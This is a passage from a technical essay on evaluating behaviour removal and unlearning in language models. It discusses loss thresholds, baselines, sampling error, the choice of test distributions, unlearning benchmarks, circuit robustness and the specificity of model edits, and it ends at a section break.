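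Other baselines can make a result look even better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a language model's internal signals from a small number of active features. Researchers often test it by substituting the rebuilt signals for the real ones and reporting the share of loss recovered, relative to a baseline in which the signals are set to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected that zeroing the signals raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They preferred to report this second comparison. It gives a loss a practical meaning, but it requires a series of models trained with different amounts of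 compute. Researchers still use the zero baseline, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

A baseline can also be too close to the original model. The denominator can then be near zero and the ratio far above 1 or below 0, as Barez and colleagues note of a similar measure. On the war sentences, the original model is only 0.16 nats better than uniform guessing, so an error of 0.07 nats in a measured loss shifts the percentage by about 45 points. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) had the same problem and instead measured the fraction of cases in which the altered model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. This fraction is always between 0 and 1, with chance at 0.5, but it ignores confidence, so it no longer measures loss.

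### Sampling error

A model's measured loss can fall on the wrong side of K by chance. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so the sample could always be missing a rare, very large loss. One remedy is to clip the loss, counting every value above 10 nats as 10. Clipping can only lower the average, so if the clipped loss is above K, the true loss is too, but a clipped loss below K doesn't prove that the true loss is below K.

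For values between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n independent samples misses the true mean by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/R²).

Some of the edits in Li and colleagues' experiment changed the loss by less than a tenth of a nat, so suppose we want to estimate the mean to within 0.07 nats with 95% confidence. If we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and R to 10, we get n = 100 × ln 40 / (2 × 0.07²), or about 37,600 texts.

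Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution on that range, including one in which half the losses are 0 and half are 10. Real losses usually vary much less. If their standard deviation is one nat, the usual normal approximation needs only (1.96/0.07)² = 784 texts, though the standard deviation has to be estimated from the sample.

Both calculations assume that samples are independent, but neighbouring tokens are usually related, and so are questions about the same passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, ignoring the grouping in that case amounts to claiming nine times as much data.

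Comparing two models on the same texts takes far fewer. Some texts are hard for every model, and a sample with too many hard texts raises both losses together. The difference between the losses is largely free of this noise. For losses A and B on the same texts,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose two models' losses each have a standard deviation of one nat and a correlation of 0.95, as might be true of a model before and after a small edit. If both are measured on the same texts, the variance of the difference is 0.1, and 78 texts are enough to measure the average difference to within 0.07 nats. With a separate sample for each model, the variance would be 2 and each sample would need 1,568 texts.

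Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two typical models must score on a coding test of 164 problems for the difference to be statistically significant. They must differ by 11 percentage points with separate samples, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Averaging helps because a model that writes its answers gives different ones each time. Loss doesn't have this noise because the probabilities for a given text can be calculated directly, so Miller recommends using these probabilities wherever a test allows it.

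Pairing two models' losses on the same samples can only help if K depends on another model. To test whether an edited model's loss is above a fixed K of 1 nat, we have to estimate that loss itself. But if K is the original model's loss plus 0.5, we only need to estimate the average difference between the two models' losses. Pairing can also help if K is 1.5 times the original's loss or equal to a retrained model's loss. These relative thresholds looked doubtful on other grounds, but they need fewer samples to test.

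### An undecided band

With a single threshold of K = 1 nat, an edit that raises the loss from 0.99 to 1.01 nats counts as removing the behaviour. More data can confirm that the loss crossed the threshold, but that doesn't make the change important.

A natural fix is to use two thresholds, K₁ and a higher K₂. A model has the behaviour if its loss is below K₁ and lacks it if its loss is above K₂. A model with a loss between the two counts as neither having nor lacking the behaviour. An edit therefore counts as removal only if it raises the loss from below K₁ to above K₂. On the four-way questions, K₁ might be 0.5, a little above the original model's loss, and K₂ might be 1.1, the loss of the model trained without the data. If an edited model had a loss of 0.8, its behaviour would be weakened, and a developer couldn't report it as intact or removed.

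With a band, researchers have to justify two numbers instead of one. The band can be narrow where performance changes abruptly, as on the benchmarks where models score near random guessing until their loss falls below a critical value. But where performance declines gradually as loss rises, any narrow band is as arbitrary as a single K.

Sampling error adds uncertainty near each threshold, so a careful evaluator would say that a model lacks the behaviour only if the whole confidence interval for its loss is above K₂. More data narrows the interval but not the band between K₁ and K₂. An evaluator who can't reach a verdict should therefore report whether the reason is sampling error or a loss that falls within the band.

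Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies a similar discipline to changes in what models write after fine-tuning. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model to measure how much apparent change is noise. When a comparison between two models detects nothing, Kaplan reports how large a change could have been missed. The equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, come from earlier work that fixed the limits in advance. Fixing K₁ and K₂ in advance matters for the same reason, since a developer who sees an edited model's loss first can always choose a K just below it.

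### When the loss is too high

Li and colleagues' definition of removal sets no upper limit on the loss, so the higher the loss, the more clearly an edit succeeds. This is questionable when the aim is to remove knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right answer to every true-or-false question a probability of 1%. Its loss is 4.6 nats, far above the 0.69 nats of a model that gives both answers equal probability, but anyone who reverses its answers will be right every time. The model must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to avoid the right ones so reliably.

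Privacy is another reason for a limit. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* aims for an error on deleted examples that is "just high enough", because an unusually high error would let an attacker work out which examples were deleted. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

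For both purposes, the loss should end up near that of a model that never learned the material. Removal would then require

K₂ < L(M*, D) < K₃,

where M* is the edited model and K₃ is somewhat above the reference loss. *BLADE* achieves something similar during unlearning. Its training objective drops to zero for a token once the predictions are spread out enough, so the method stops pushing.

An upper limit is less necessary for toxicity. A developer who wants a model never to write a certain slur has no reason to object if the slur's probability falls to one in a billion. But such a token can dominate the average loss. In the earlier example of a 20-token post, lowering one slur's probability from 0.05 to one in a billion raised the average loss by 0.9 nats. If each token's loss is clipped at 10 nats, the same change raises the average by only 0.35 nats. Clipping therefore limits how much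 a few extreme tokens can contribute to a claim of removal, without penalising the model for avoiding them.

Even with an upper limit, an average over a mixture can hide behaviour that is still intact. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 nats on half of the four-way questions and 2.7 on the other half. Its average is 1.4, almost the same as uniform guessing, though it answers half the questions confidently and correctly. *FaLW* (2026) avoids this by setting a limit for each example, which it counts as over-forgotten if the unlearned model gives the right label a probability lower than the retrained model's by more than a set tolerance. A matching limit on how far the probability can exceed the retrained model's would catch the questions that the model still answers well. Such a test is stricter than any threshold on L(M, D), but it needs a reference probability for every example from a retrained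 model, which developers of large language models rarely have.

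## Choosing the distribution

A threshold gives a verdict only on a particular distribution. If the distribution changes, the verdict can change too, even when the model, the loss function and K stay the same. A distribution D over inputs x and labels y factors into

D(x, y) = D(x) D(y | x),

so a researcher has to choose how often each input occurs and which labels go with it.

### Labels

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer on every yes-or-no question. Its loss on these questions is 0.11 nats if the labels are the right answers and 2.30 nats if they are the wrong ones. If K = 1, the model has the behaviour of answering correctly but not the behaviour of answering incorrectly.

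If the loss threshold K is too high, a model can count as both answering correctly and answering incorrectly. If p is the probability of the right answer, the two losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p). Their sum is at least 2 ln 2, so at least one of them is ln 2 (about 0.69) or more. A developer who wants the two behaviours to exclude each other therefore needs a K of ln 2 or less. At K = 1, for example, a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has both behaviours.

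High loss on the true answers to a set of questions doesn't determine what the model writes instead. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods and found that models trained only to suppress the right answer sometimes produced gibberish or harmful inventions. When asked about an incident in the life of the singer Britney Spears, one edited model made up a different scandal. A developer who wants refusals also has to require low loss on a second distribution, which has the same questions with refusals as labels.

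The loss also depends on how the answer is worded. If a model always gives the right answer but divides its probability evenly among 20 phrasings, its loss on any one of them is ln 20 = 3.0 nats for the whole answer. Scoring a single keyword avoids part of this problem. Jones and colleagues did this in some of their tests on dangerous substances, calculating the probability of one informative word given the query and the start of the answer.

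### Weights

Suppose a model has a loss of 4 nats on common insults and 9 nats on rare ones. If common insults make up 90% of D, the average loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 nats. If they make up half of D, it is 6.5 nats. With K = 5, the model has the behaviour in the first case but not in the second, although both distributions contain the same texts. By the earlier formula for mixtures, the result changes when the share of common insults falls to 80%.

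Researchers can choose how to weight their data without noticing. For example, if one post has 90 tokens with a loss of 4 nats per token, and another has 10 tokens with a loss of 9 nats per token, the average loss is 4.5 nats over tokens but 6.5 nats over posts.

A natural choice is to weight inputs by how often users send them. The average loss then describes typical use, but a rare category hardly affects it, however harmful that category is. Weighting all categories equally gives rare ones as much influence as common ones, but no real stream of queries would produce the resulting average. Usage also changes. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt theirs.

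Uneven weights can affect unlearning as well as its measurement. *FaLW* describes experiments with forget sets in which the number of examples from the k-th largest class is proportional to k^(−γ). With ten classes and γ = 2, the largest class would supply 65% of the examples and the smallest 0.6%. As γ increased, existing methods went from forgetting the largest classes too much to forgetting them too little.

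### Boundaries

People usually request removal by name. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", shows that a name leaves much of the distribution unspecified. A request to forget Stephen King could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Suppose an edited model has a loss of 6 nats on each of the first three and 1.5 nats on the last. With equal weights and K = 5, the edit has removed "Stephen King" if D excludes the adaptations, but if D includes them, the average loss falls to 4.9 nats and the behaviour remains.

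The other example is the fact that Paris is the capital of France. This fact fits in one sentence, but it implies others, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If D leaves these out, a model can pass the test and still reveal the fact when asked about the tower. If D includes them, the developer may have to damage knowledge about the tower that they were not asked to remove.

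Yoon and colleagues conclude that an application's policy sets such goals, and they would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely listed dataset. The loss-based definition can accommodate a policy if someone first writes it as a rule for drawing examples. Researchers who try to remove knowledge of whole entities face the same task. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes that nobody explicitly defines the target knowledge in this setting, so researchers must construct forget data to represent it.

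Peleg and colleagues made such boundaries explicit in a benchmark called SUITE. For each of four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster, they chose 25 facts and asked about each in three ways. For example, they asked directly how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart in the Challenger disaster. In reverse, they asked which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. In the indirect version, they referred to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming it.

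RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal signals on forget-set text in a random direction. It was one of the methods trained on an earlier dataset and tested on a small Llama model. After RMU, the model revealed 4% of the facts when asked direct questions, 80% when indirect questions were included, and 100% when asked reverse questions. An evaluator whose D contained only direct questions would have reported near-complete removal.

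SUITE also includes questions just outside the boundary, which the model should still answer. Some are about the same shuttle's earlier flights. Others share only a word with the topic, such as how deep the Challenger Deep is, or only a sentence pattern, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, cut accuracy from 70% to 42% on the shared-word questions and from 36% to 6% on the shared-pattern questions.

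Peleg and colleagues trained GradDiff on their own data, which includes such questions in the retain set. Its average accuracy on everything it was meant to keep rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model, and the share of facts that leaked under any phrasing fell from 16% to 4%. The examples of what to keep therefore helped determine what GradDiff removed. RMU still leaked every fact when trained on the new data.

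### Selection

Li and colleagues defined D as a distribution over toxic sequences on which the model already has low loss, rather than over all toxic text. If every text in D has a loss below 5 nats, the average is also below 5, so with K = 5 the behaviour exists by construction. Any model with a loss below 5 nats on at least one toxic text would have the behaviour.

The choice of distribution can change whether a model counts as having a behaviour. GPT-2 Small had an average loss of 4.954 nats on all the held-out toxic text and 4.435 on the texts with a loss below 5. With a loss threshold of K = 4.7, the model has the behaviour on the selected texts but not on toxic text in general.

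Selection can also make an edit look effective when it isn't. Suppose the losses on a collection of texts are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 nats and a standard deviation of 1. An edit changes the losses at random but leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged, and the correlation between the old and new losses is 0.95. Among texts with losses below 5 nats before the edit, the average loss rises from 4.20 to 4.24. This happens because the selection favoured texts on which the original model did well by chance, and any change to the model removes some of that luck.

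Li and colleagues' results include a rise of about this size. After they ablated 84 edges in GPT-2, its loss was lower than the original model's on toxic text as a whole, at 4.895 nats, but slightly higher on the selected texts, at 4.470 nats. Selection alone could explain this rise. Ablating 84 random edges and measuring the loss on the same texts would help show how much of the rise comes from selection.

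Evaluators still have a good reason to select data that a model already knows, since they can't test the removal of knowledge it never had. *Confess What You Know* (2026), which deals with forget sets that don't match what a model knows, adds that a single query often doesn't bring out everything the model knows about an entity. A sensible compromise is to use one set of questions to find the entities that a model knows and a fresh set to measure its loss before and after the edit.

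### Samples that stand for a distribution

An unlearning method receives a finite forget set, not D itself, and many distributions could have produced the same set. Five night-time photographs of the Tokyo Tower could be a sample of pictures of that tower, of illuminated towers, or of landmarks in Japan. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) state formally in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a forget set containing only some of the training examples of a behaviour doesn't uniquely specify that behaviour.

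They illustrate the consequences with a model that classifies shapes, where the forget set consists of two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three examples still recognises circles, because many others remain in the training data, but it no longer recognises the star, which had few others like it. Removing the sample's influence therefore removes very little of the behaviour "recognising circles". If the forget set is instead a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", the model probably calls this cat a chair only because it saw that pair in training, so removing the pair's influence also removes the behaviour.

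Some researchers explicitly treat the unwanted domain as a probability distribution. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose deletion moves a dataset far from an unwanted distribution while keeping it close to a wanted one. On data that included toxic comments and spam messages, choosing examples by distance required 15–72% fewer deletions than choosing at random. Pandey (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, treats the problem as a hypothesis test between the edited data and the two domains, and derives guarantees for finite samples. Both approaches edit training data, so they don't show whether an existing model has lost the behaviour.

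The obvious check for an existing model is to measure forgetting on examples that the unlearning method never saw. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that many benchmarks for models that take both images and text don't do this, and introduced one called GEMMU that does. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept is in either the forget set or the retain set, and has five training examples and ten test examples. The test examples use different images and reworded questions. Questions either show a picture of the concept or name it in text.

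The benchmark paper reports results for nine unlearning methods on two models, with each method tuned using only the training examples. In an example the paper presents as representative, accuracy on the forget set was well below accuracy on unseen examples of the same concepts, while accuracy on the retain set was above accuracy on unseen examples of the retained concepts. An evaluator who tested only on the training examples would have overestimated both the forgetting and the preservation. The difference was much larger for questions with images than for questions in text. This makes sense because a tower looks different from every angle, while its name stays the same. For a password or a credit card number, which is one exact string, testing on the training example may be enough.

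The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered correctly on unseen examples. KL Min raises the loss on the forget set and penalises changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.

| | To forget, with image | To forget, text only | To keep, with image | To keep, text only |
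|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| GradDiff | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| KL Min | 88.8 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| RMU | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

RMU looks like the best method in the table if D contains only questions with images, but it has removed almost nothing if D contains only questions in text. The model still has the knowledge but can no longer connect it with the picture. GradDiff and SCRUB greatly reduce accuracy on both kinds of question, though SCRUB leaves more of the knowledge intact when the question is in text. GradDiff does the most damage to what the model should keep. The paper gives a theoretical argument that some such damage is unavoidable for knowledge from pre-training.

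The example multiple-choice questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. A model that gets 2.5% right either often fails to choose a valid option or still distinguishes the correct option and avoids it, like the model that reverses true-or-false answers.

Unseen examples can't correct a forget set that represents the wrong target. *Confess What You Know* compared forget sets built in different ways, using gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. The probability of the answers to be forgotten fell from 0.990 to 0.303 with what the paper calls the gold-standard set, but only to 0.385 and 0.540 with two alternatives. In all three cases, the probability of answers the model should have kept fell by about as much, so none of the edits was specific to its target.

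### One task and 75 circuits

Changing the distribution can also change the circuit that researchers find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task whose logic is the same for any words. The model receives five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that samples from all four in proportion to frequency. They used Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

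The smallest model's results show that word frequency can affect whether a model has a behaviour. It copied correctly in 30% of sequences from the band with the rarest words and in 67% from the band with the most common. If the loss is the error rate and the threshold is 50%, the model has the behaviour of copying the most common words but not the rarest. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band.

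The circuits differed in structure. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of the edges that appeared in either, compared with 38.5% for two circuits from the same band. The gap is statistically reliable, but drawing a new sample from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did.

These differences had little effect on what the circuits computed. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in only one band recovered none of that performance on their own. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved performance on other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band they came from.

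Failing to find a difference is informative only if the method could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, the same procedure found differences in structure and function. The procedure could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points in the copying task, and the researchers did not look for specialisation inside components.

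These results support the paper's warning against speaking of "the" circuit for a task, since even a new sample from the same D can give a different circuit that works equally well. They also show that behaviours and mechanisms need not correspond one to one. Under the loss-based definition, copying rare words and copying common words are separate behaviours because their distributions differ, but the larger models appear to use one mechanism for both. Disabling that mechanism to remove one behaviour would probably remove the other.

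### Rare failures

Even with the right distribution, an average can hide inputs on which a model or a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined three published circuits that other researchers had judged mainly by their average match to the full model. One completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. Another completes the documentation of a Python function. The third is for the sentences about wars.

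One experiment tested each circuit on a million pairs of inputs. It ran the circuit on the first input of each pair, replaced all signals outside the circuit with signals from the second, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.

| KL divergence | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
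| Wars | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The means are already high, partly because the test paired inputs more freely than the original studies did. The first circuit's worst failures came when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences. The dataset uses only eight objects, all equally often, so the romantic ones are not rare. The circuit for sentences about wars failed mildly, since its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

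Rare failures matter most when the behaviour is harmful. Suppose a model has a loss of 20 nats on a harmful answer for most queries, but only 0.5 nats for one query in a thousand. Its average loss is 19.98 nats, so it lacks the behaviour at K = 10. Yet it gives the harmful answer to each of the rare queries with probability 0.61, or about 600 times in a million queries overall. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that many queries to safety-trained models yield a harmful response only after thousands of samples, and that innocent rewordings can change the probability by orders of magnitude. A test that samples one response to one wording of each request would miss most of these failures.

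Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. For a fixed target answer, the negative logarithm of its probability is its total loss, so the most dangerous queries are those with the lowest loss. Let ℓ(n) be the loss that only one query in n falls below. They assume that for large n

ℓ(n) = C n^(−c),

and estimate C and c from the ten lowest losses in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has a loss below 12 nats and one in 1,000 has a loss below 9. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the loss by 0.75, so one query in 100,000 should have a loss below 5.1 nats. The probability of the answer rises from six in a million to six in a thousand.

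In tests on dangerous substances, the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Because the method relies on only ten of the queries, its forecasts depend heavily on which queries the test happens to include.

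Jones and colleagues found that risk can also be high across many queries even when the worst single query is unlikely to succeed. They call this the aggregate risk. For example, the 12-token answer had a 46% chance of appearing in 100,000 queries.

### Average, quantile and worst case

The definition could use something other than the average. If ℓ is the loss on a single pair, three versions are possible:

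- average: the mean of ℓ over D is below K;
- quantile: ℓ is below K on at least a share 1 − ε of D;
- worst case: ℓ is below K on every pair that D can produce.

The table applies them to four models with K = 1 and ε = 5%.

| Losses in nats | Mean | Average version | Quantile version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every pair | 0.90 | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| 0.2 on 99% of pairs, 20 on 1% | 0.40 | Has it | Has it | Lacks it |
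| 0.1 on 97%, 40 on 3% | 1.30 | Lacks it | Has it | Lacks it |
| 0.1 on 90%, 5 on 10% | 0.59 | Has it | Lacks it | Lacks it |

The worst-case version doesn't depend on weights, so the 90/10 and 50/50 mixtures of insults would give the same result. It also guarantees that a model with a behaviour has every part of it. But the distribution's boundaries matter even more, because a single mislabelled pair can determine the result. The worst-case version is also unsuitable for ordinary text, because even a perfect predictor would fail: its loss is high whenever the text takes an unlikely turn.

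The quantile version allows for some unlikely or mislabelled pairs, but a model can satisfy it while failing on a whole category. If a category makes up a share w of D, the model may fail on up to ε/w of that category. With ε = 5%, it may fail on half of a category that makes up 10% of D, or on all of one that makes up 5%.

A quantile is easier to check than an average, because one enormous loss that the sample missed can't change it much. If at least 1% of pairs had a loss above K, a sample of 299 independent pairs would include one of them with at least 95% probability. The largest loss in such a sample is therefore an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, though often a loose one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 99.5th percentile of a sample of 1,049 pairs is also an upper bound, with the same confidence. A sample can establish the worst case only if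 it includes every pair in D.

A strict claim that a model lacks a behaviour has to require a loss above K on every pair, or on all but a small share of them. If a model had the behaviour only when its loss was low on every pair, and lacked it otherwise, a developer could remove the behaviour by raising the loss on a single pair. When a model meets neither this standard nor the strict standard for having the behaviour, the case is undecided.

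SUITE applies a strict standard of this kind to written answers instead of loss. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it under any of 45 phrasings. If each phrasing independently had a 5% chance of revealing the fact, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did, though the average leakage would be only 5%. In practice the phrasings are related, so the difference is likely to be smaller. But the strict result still depends on how many phrasings the evaluator tries, so a claim that no phrasing reveals a fact means little without that number.

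## What removing a behaviour requires

Li and colleagues' definition of removal starts with a model M that has the behaviour D and sets two conditions for an edited model M\*. The first, *efficacy*, is that the loss on D rises above the threshold:

L(M\*, D) > K.

The second, *specificity*, is that the edit does no harm elsewhere. For every behaviour D′ of the original model that is completely disjoint from D,

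L(M\*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′).

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A model that gives every token the same probability has lost D along with every other behaviour, while an unedited model still has all of them, including D. Meeting both conditions is harder, and how much harder depends on what "completely disjoint" means.

### Total variation distance

Li and colleagues measure disjointness by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions over separate pairs, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

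δ(D, D′) = ½ Σ |D(x, y) − D′(x, y)|.

Suppose D follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" half the time and "the" half the time, while D′ follows it with "the" a quarter of the time and "your" three quarters of the time. The differences are 0.5 for "all", 0.25 for "the" and 0.75 for "your", so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.75. The two distributions share the remaining 0.25 of probability. The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no pair can come from both.

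The distance compares input-output pairs, so two distributions can share every input and still be disjoint. If D pairs hostile messages with insults and D′ pairs the same messages with polite replies, their distance is 1. An edit that removes the insults must then leave the model at least as good at predicting the polite replies as it was before.

Total variation distance also doesn't account for how similar two texts are. If D consists of forty offensive posts, the same posts with one comma moved are disjoint from D. The original model probably predicts both sets about equally well, so if it has the behaviour D, it also has the behaviour defined by the altered posts, and specificity requires the edit to preserve that one. With such a narrow D, the definition forbids the generalisation a developer would hope for. Other distances do account for similarity. For example, the Wasserstein distance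 measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it would put the two sets of posts close together, but someone must first decide how far apart any two texts are. With total variation distance, a developer who wants the edit to cover the variants has to include them in D.

### What specificity demands of each pair

If D never produces the pair (x, y), the distribution that always returns this pair is disjoint from D. That distribution is a behaviour of the original model if p(y|x) is above e^(−K), and the edited model must then give y at least as much probability as the original did. With K = 5, this requirement applies to every label outside D that the original model gave a probability above 0.7%.

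Mixtures extend the rule to less likely labels. The toy model gives "the" a probability of 0.33, which is a loss of 1.11 nats, so with K = 1 predicting "the" is not a behaviour by itself. But an equal mixture of this pair and one that the model predicts almost with certainty has an average loss of about 0.55, so the mixture is a behaviour. If an edit lowers the probability of "the" to 0.05, the average loss rises to 1.50, which breaks the specificity condition. The edit can't offset this by improving the other pair, whose loss is already close to zero.

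In general, let one pair outside D have a loss ℓ₁ below K and another a loss ℓ₂ above K. An edit may raise the second loss by b only if it lowers the first by at least

b (K − ℓ₁)/(ℓ₂ − K).

This must hold for every well-predicted pair outside D, including those whose loss is already almost zero. So in practice, no label outside D can lose more than a tiny fraction of its probability. Because the probabilities for each input add up to 1, no label can gain much either on an input that D never uses, so the edited model's predictions on those inputs must be almost identical to the original's.

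On inputs that D uses, an edit has to move probability from D's labels to other labels. Suppose D always labels "So long and thanks for" with "all", and K = 1. Lowering the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.10 raises the loss on D from 0.82 to 2.30 nats. If the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion, "the" rises to 0.53, "your" to 0.24 and "that" to 0.13. No label outside D has become less likely, so the edit meets both conditions.

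The edit has also given the model a new behaviour, because the loss on "the" has fallen from 1.11 to 0.63 nats, which is below the threshold. The definition allows this because it only limits rises in loss. For the same reason, it would allow an edit that replaced insults with threats, if D contained no threats.

A lookup table that stored a separate probability for every label after every input could make this change throughout D without lowering any other probability, as long as each input had at least one label outside D to receive the probability removed. The two conditions are therefore compatible in principle. A neural network, however, uses the same weights for all its inputs, so a change that makes an insult less likely also shifts its predictions on train timetables. Some of those probabilities will fall, and a single decrease breaks the condition. Real edits will rarely if ever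 satisfy it exactly, so the practical question is how far they fall short.

Li and colleagues also describe specificity more loosely, as low loss on all disjoint behaviours for which the original model had low loss. This allows the loss to rise as long as it stays below K. With K = 5, the probability of a label could fall from nearly 1 to 0.0075, a loss of 4.9 nats. But mixtures rule out much of this increase too. An equal mixture of that input-label pair and another with a loss of 6 nats had an average loss of about 3 nats before the edit and has 5.45 afterwards, which is above K, so the model has lost the behaviour defined by the mixture.

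### Comparing outputs before and after an edit

If predictions outside D must stay as they were, the obvious test is to compare them before and after the edit. Most researchers who edit facts in language models instead ask the edited model unrelated questions and score its answers against reference answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that these scores measure specificity poorly and that researchers should compare outputs instead.

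They also asked an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common dataset for testing model edits. A second language model judged that only 33% of its answers agreed with the reference answers. Even on the questions where they agreed, the model passed a strict test only 0.5% of the time, because passing requires ranking every token of the reference answer first. The model might well write "MIT", for example, where the reference has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

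A more lenient score is the share of tokens in the reference answer that the model ranks first when it has the earlier ones in its input. This was 40.6% on the questions where the model agreed with the reference and 37.6% on the others, so it hardly depended on whether the model knew the answer. Once "Massachusetts" is in the input, "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess whatever the question was. Cross-entropy averaged over the tokens of an answer has the same weakness. Li and colleagues' condition does avoid one of the problems, because it covers only behaviours that the original model had, which excludes low loss on questions that the model never answered well.

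Liu and colleagues then edited 2,000 facts at once with MEMIT, a method that has a setting for how strongly to protect other knowledge. They varied this setting and measured the effect on unrelated ZsRE questions. The last two columns compare the edited and original models' predictions for the first token of the answer.

| Weight on protecting other knowledge | Reference tokens ranked first | KL divergence from the original predictions | Most probable token unchanged |
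|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% |
| 150 | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

Even with the weakest protection, the edited model scored slightly higher on accuracy than the original, but its most probable first token changed on 70% of the unrelated questions. With the strongest protection, it still changed on 17%, which gives some idea of how much a real network differs from the lookup table.

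Accuracy scores were also unstable across datasets. When the researchers ranked ten editing methods on ZsRE and on a second dataset, the two rankings by accuracy had an average rank correlation of only 0.10, compared with 0.82 for rankings by change in output.

These figures make the case look slightly stronger than it is. The protection setting limits how much the edit changes the network's internal signals on other text, so a measure of change in the output was likely to track the setting anyway. Some of the changes may also be harmless. Editing thousands of short answers into a model probably teaches it to answer briefly, and starting an answer with "Hugo" instead of "The" changes the first token without changing the model's knowledge. The comparison also covers only the first token, so it misses an edit that damages only the rest of the answer.

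On any one distribution, comparing outputs differs from Li and colleagues' condition because it penalises improvements as well as damage, while their condition lets loss fall freely. The two nearly coincide for inputs outside D when all disjoint behaviours are considered at once, because one label can gain probability only if another loses it. An evaluator who can test only a few distributions therefore gets closer to the full condition by comparing outputs than by scoring reference answers.

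Removing the behaviour has to change the model's output on inputs that D uses. The new predictions on those inputs should therefore be compared with a modified version of the original predictions, in which D's labels are deleted and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. If D's labels had total probability q, the KL divergence of this reference from the original predictions is −ln(1 − q), which is the smallest possible for any predictions that exclude those labels. For example, if the original model followed a prompt with an insult 5% of the time, removing the insults requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.05 nats on that prompt.

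### When distributions overlap

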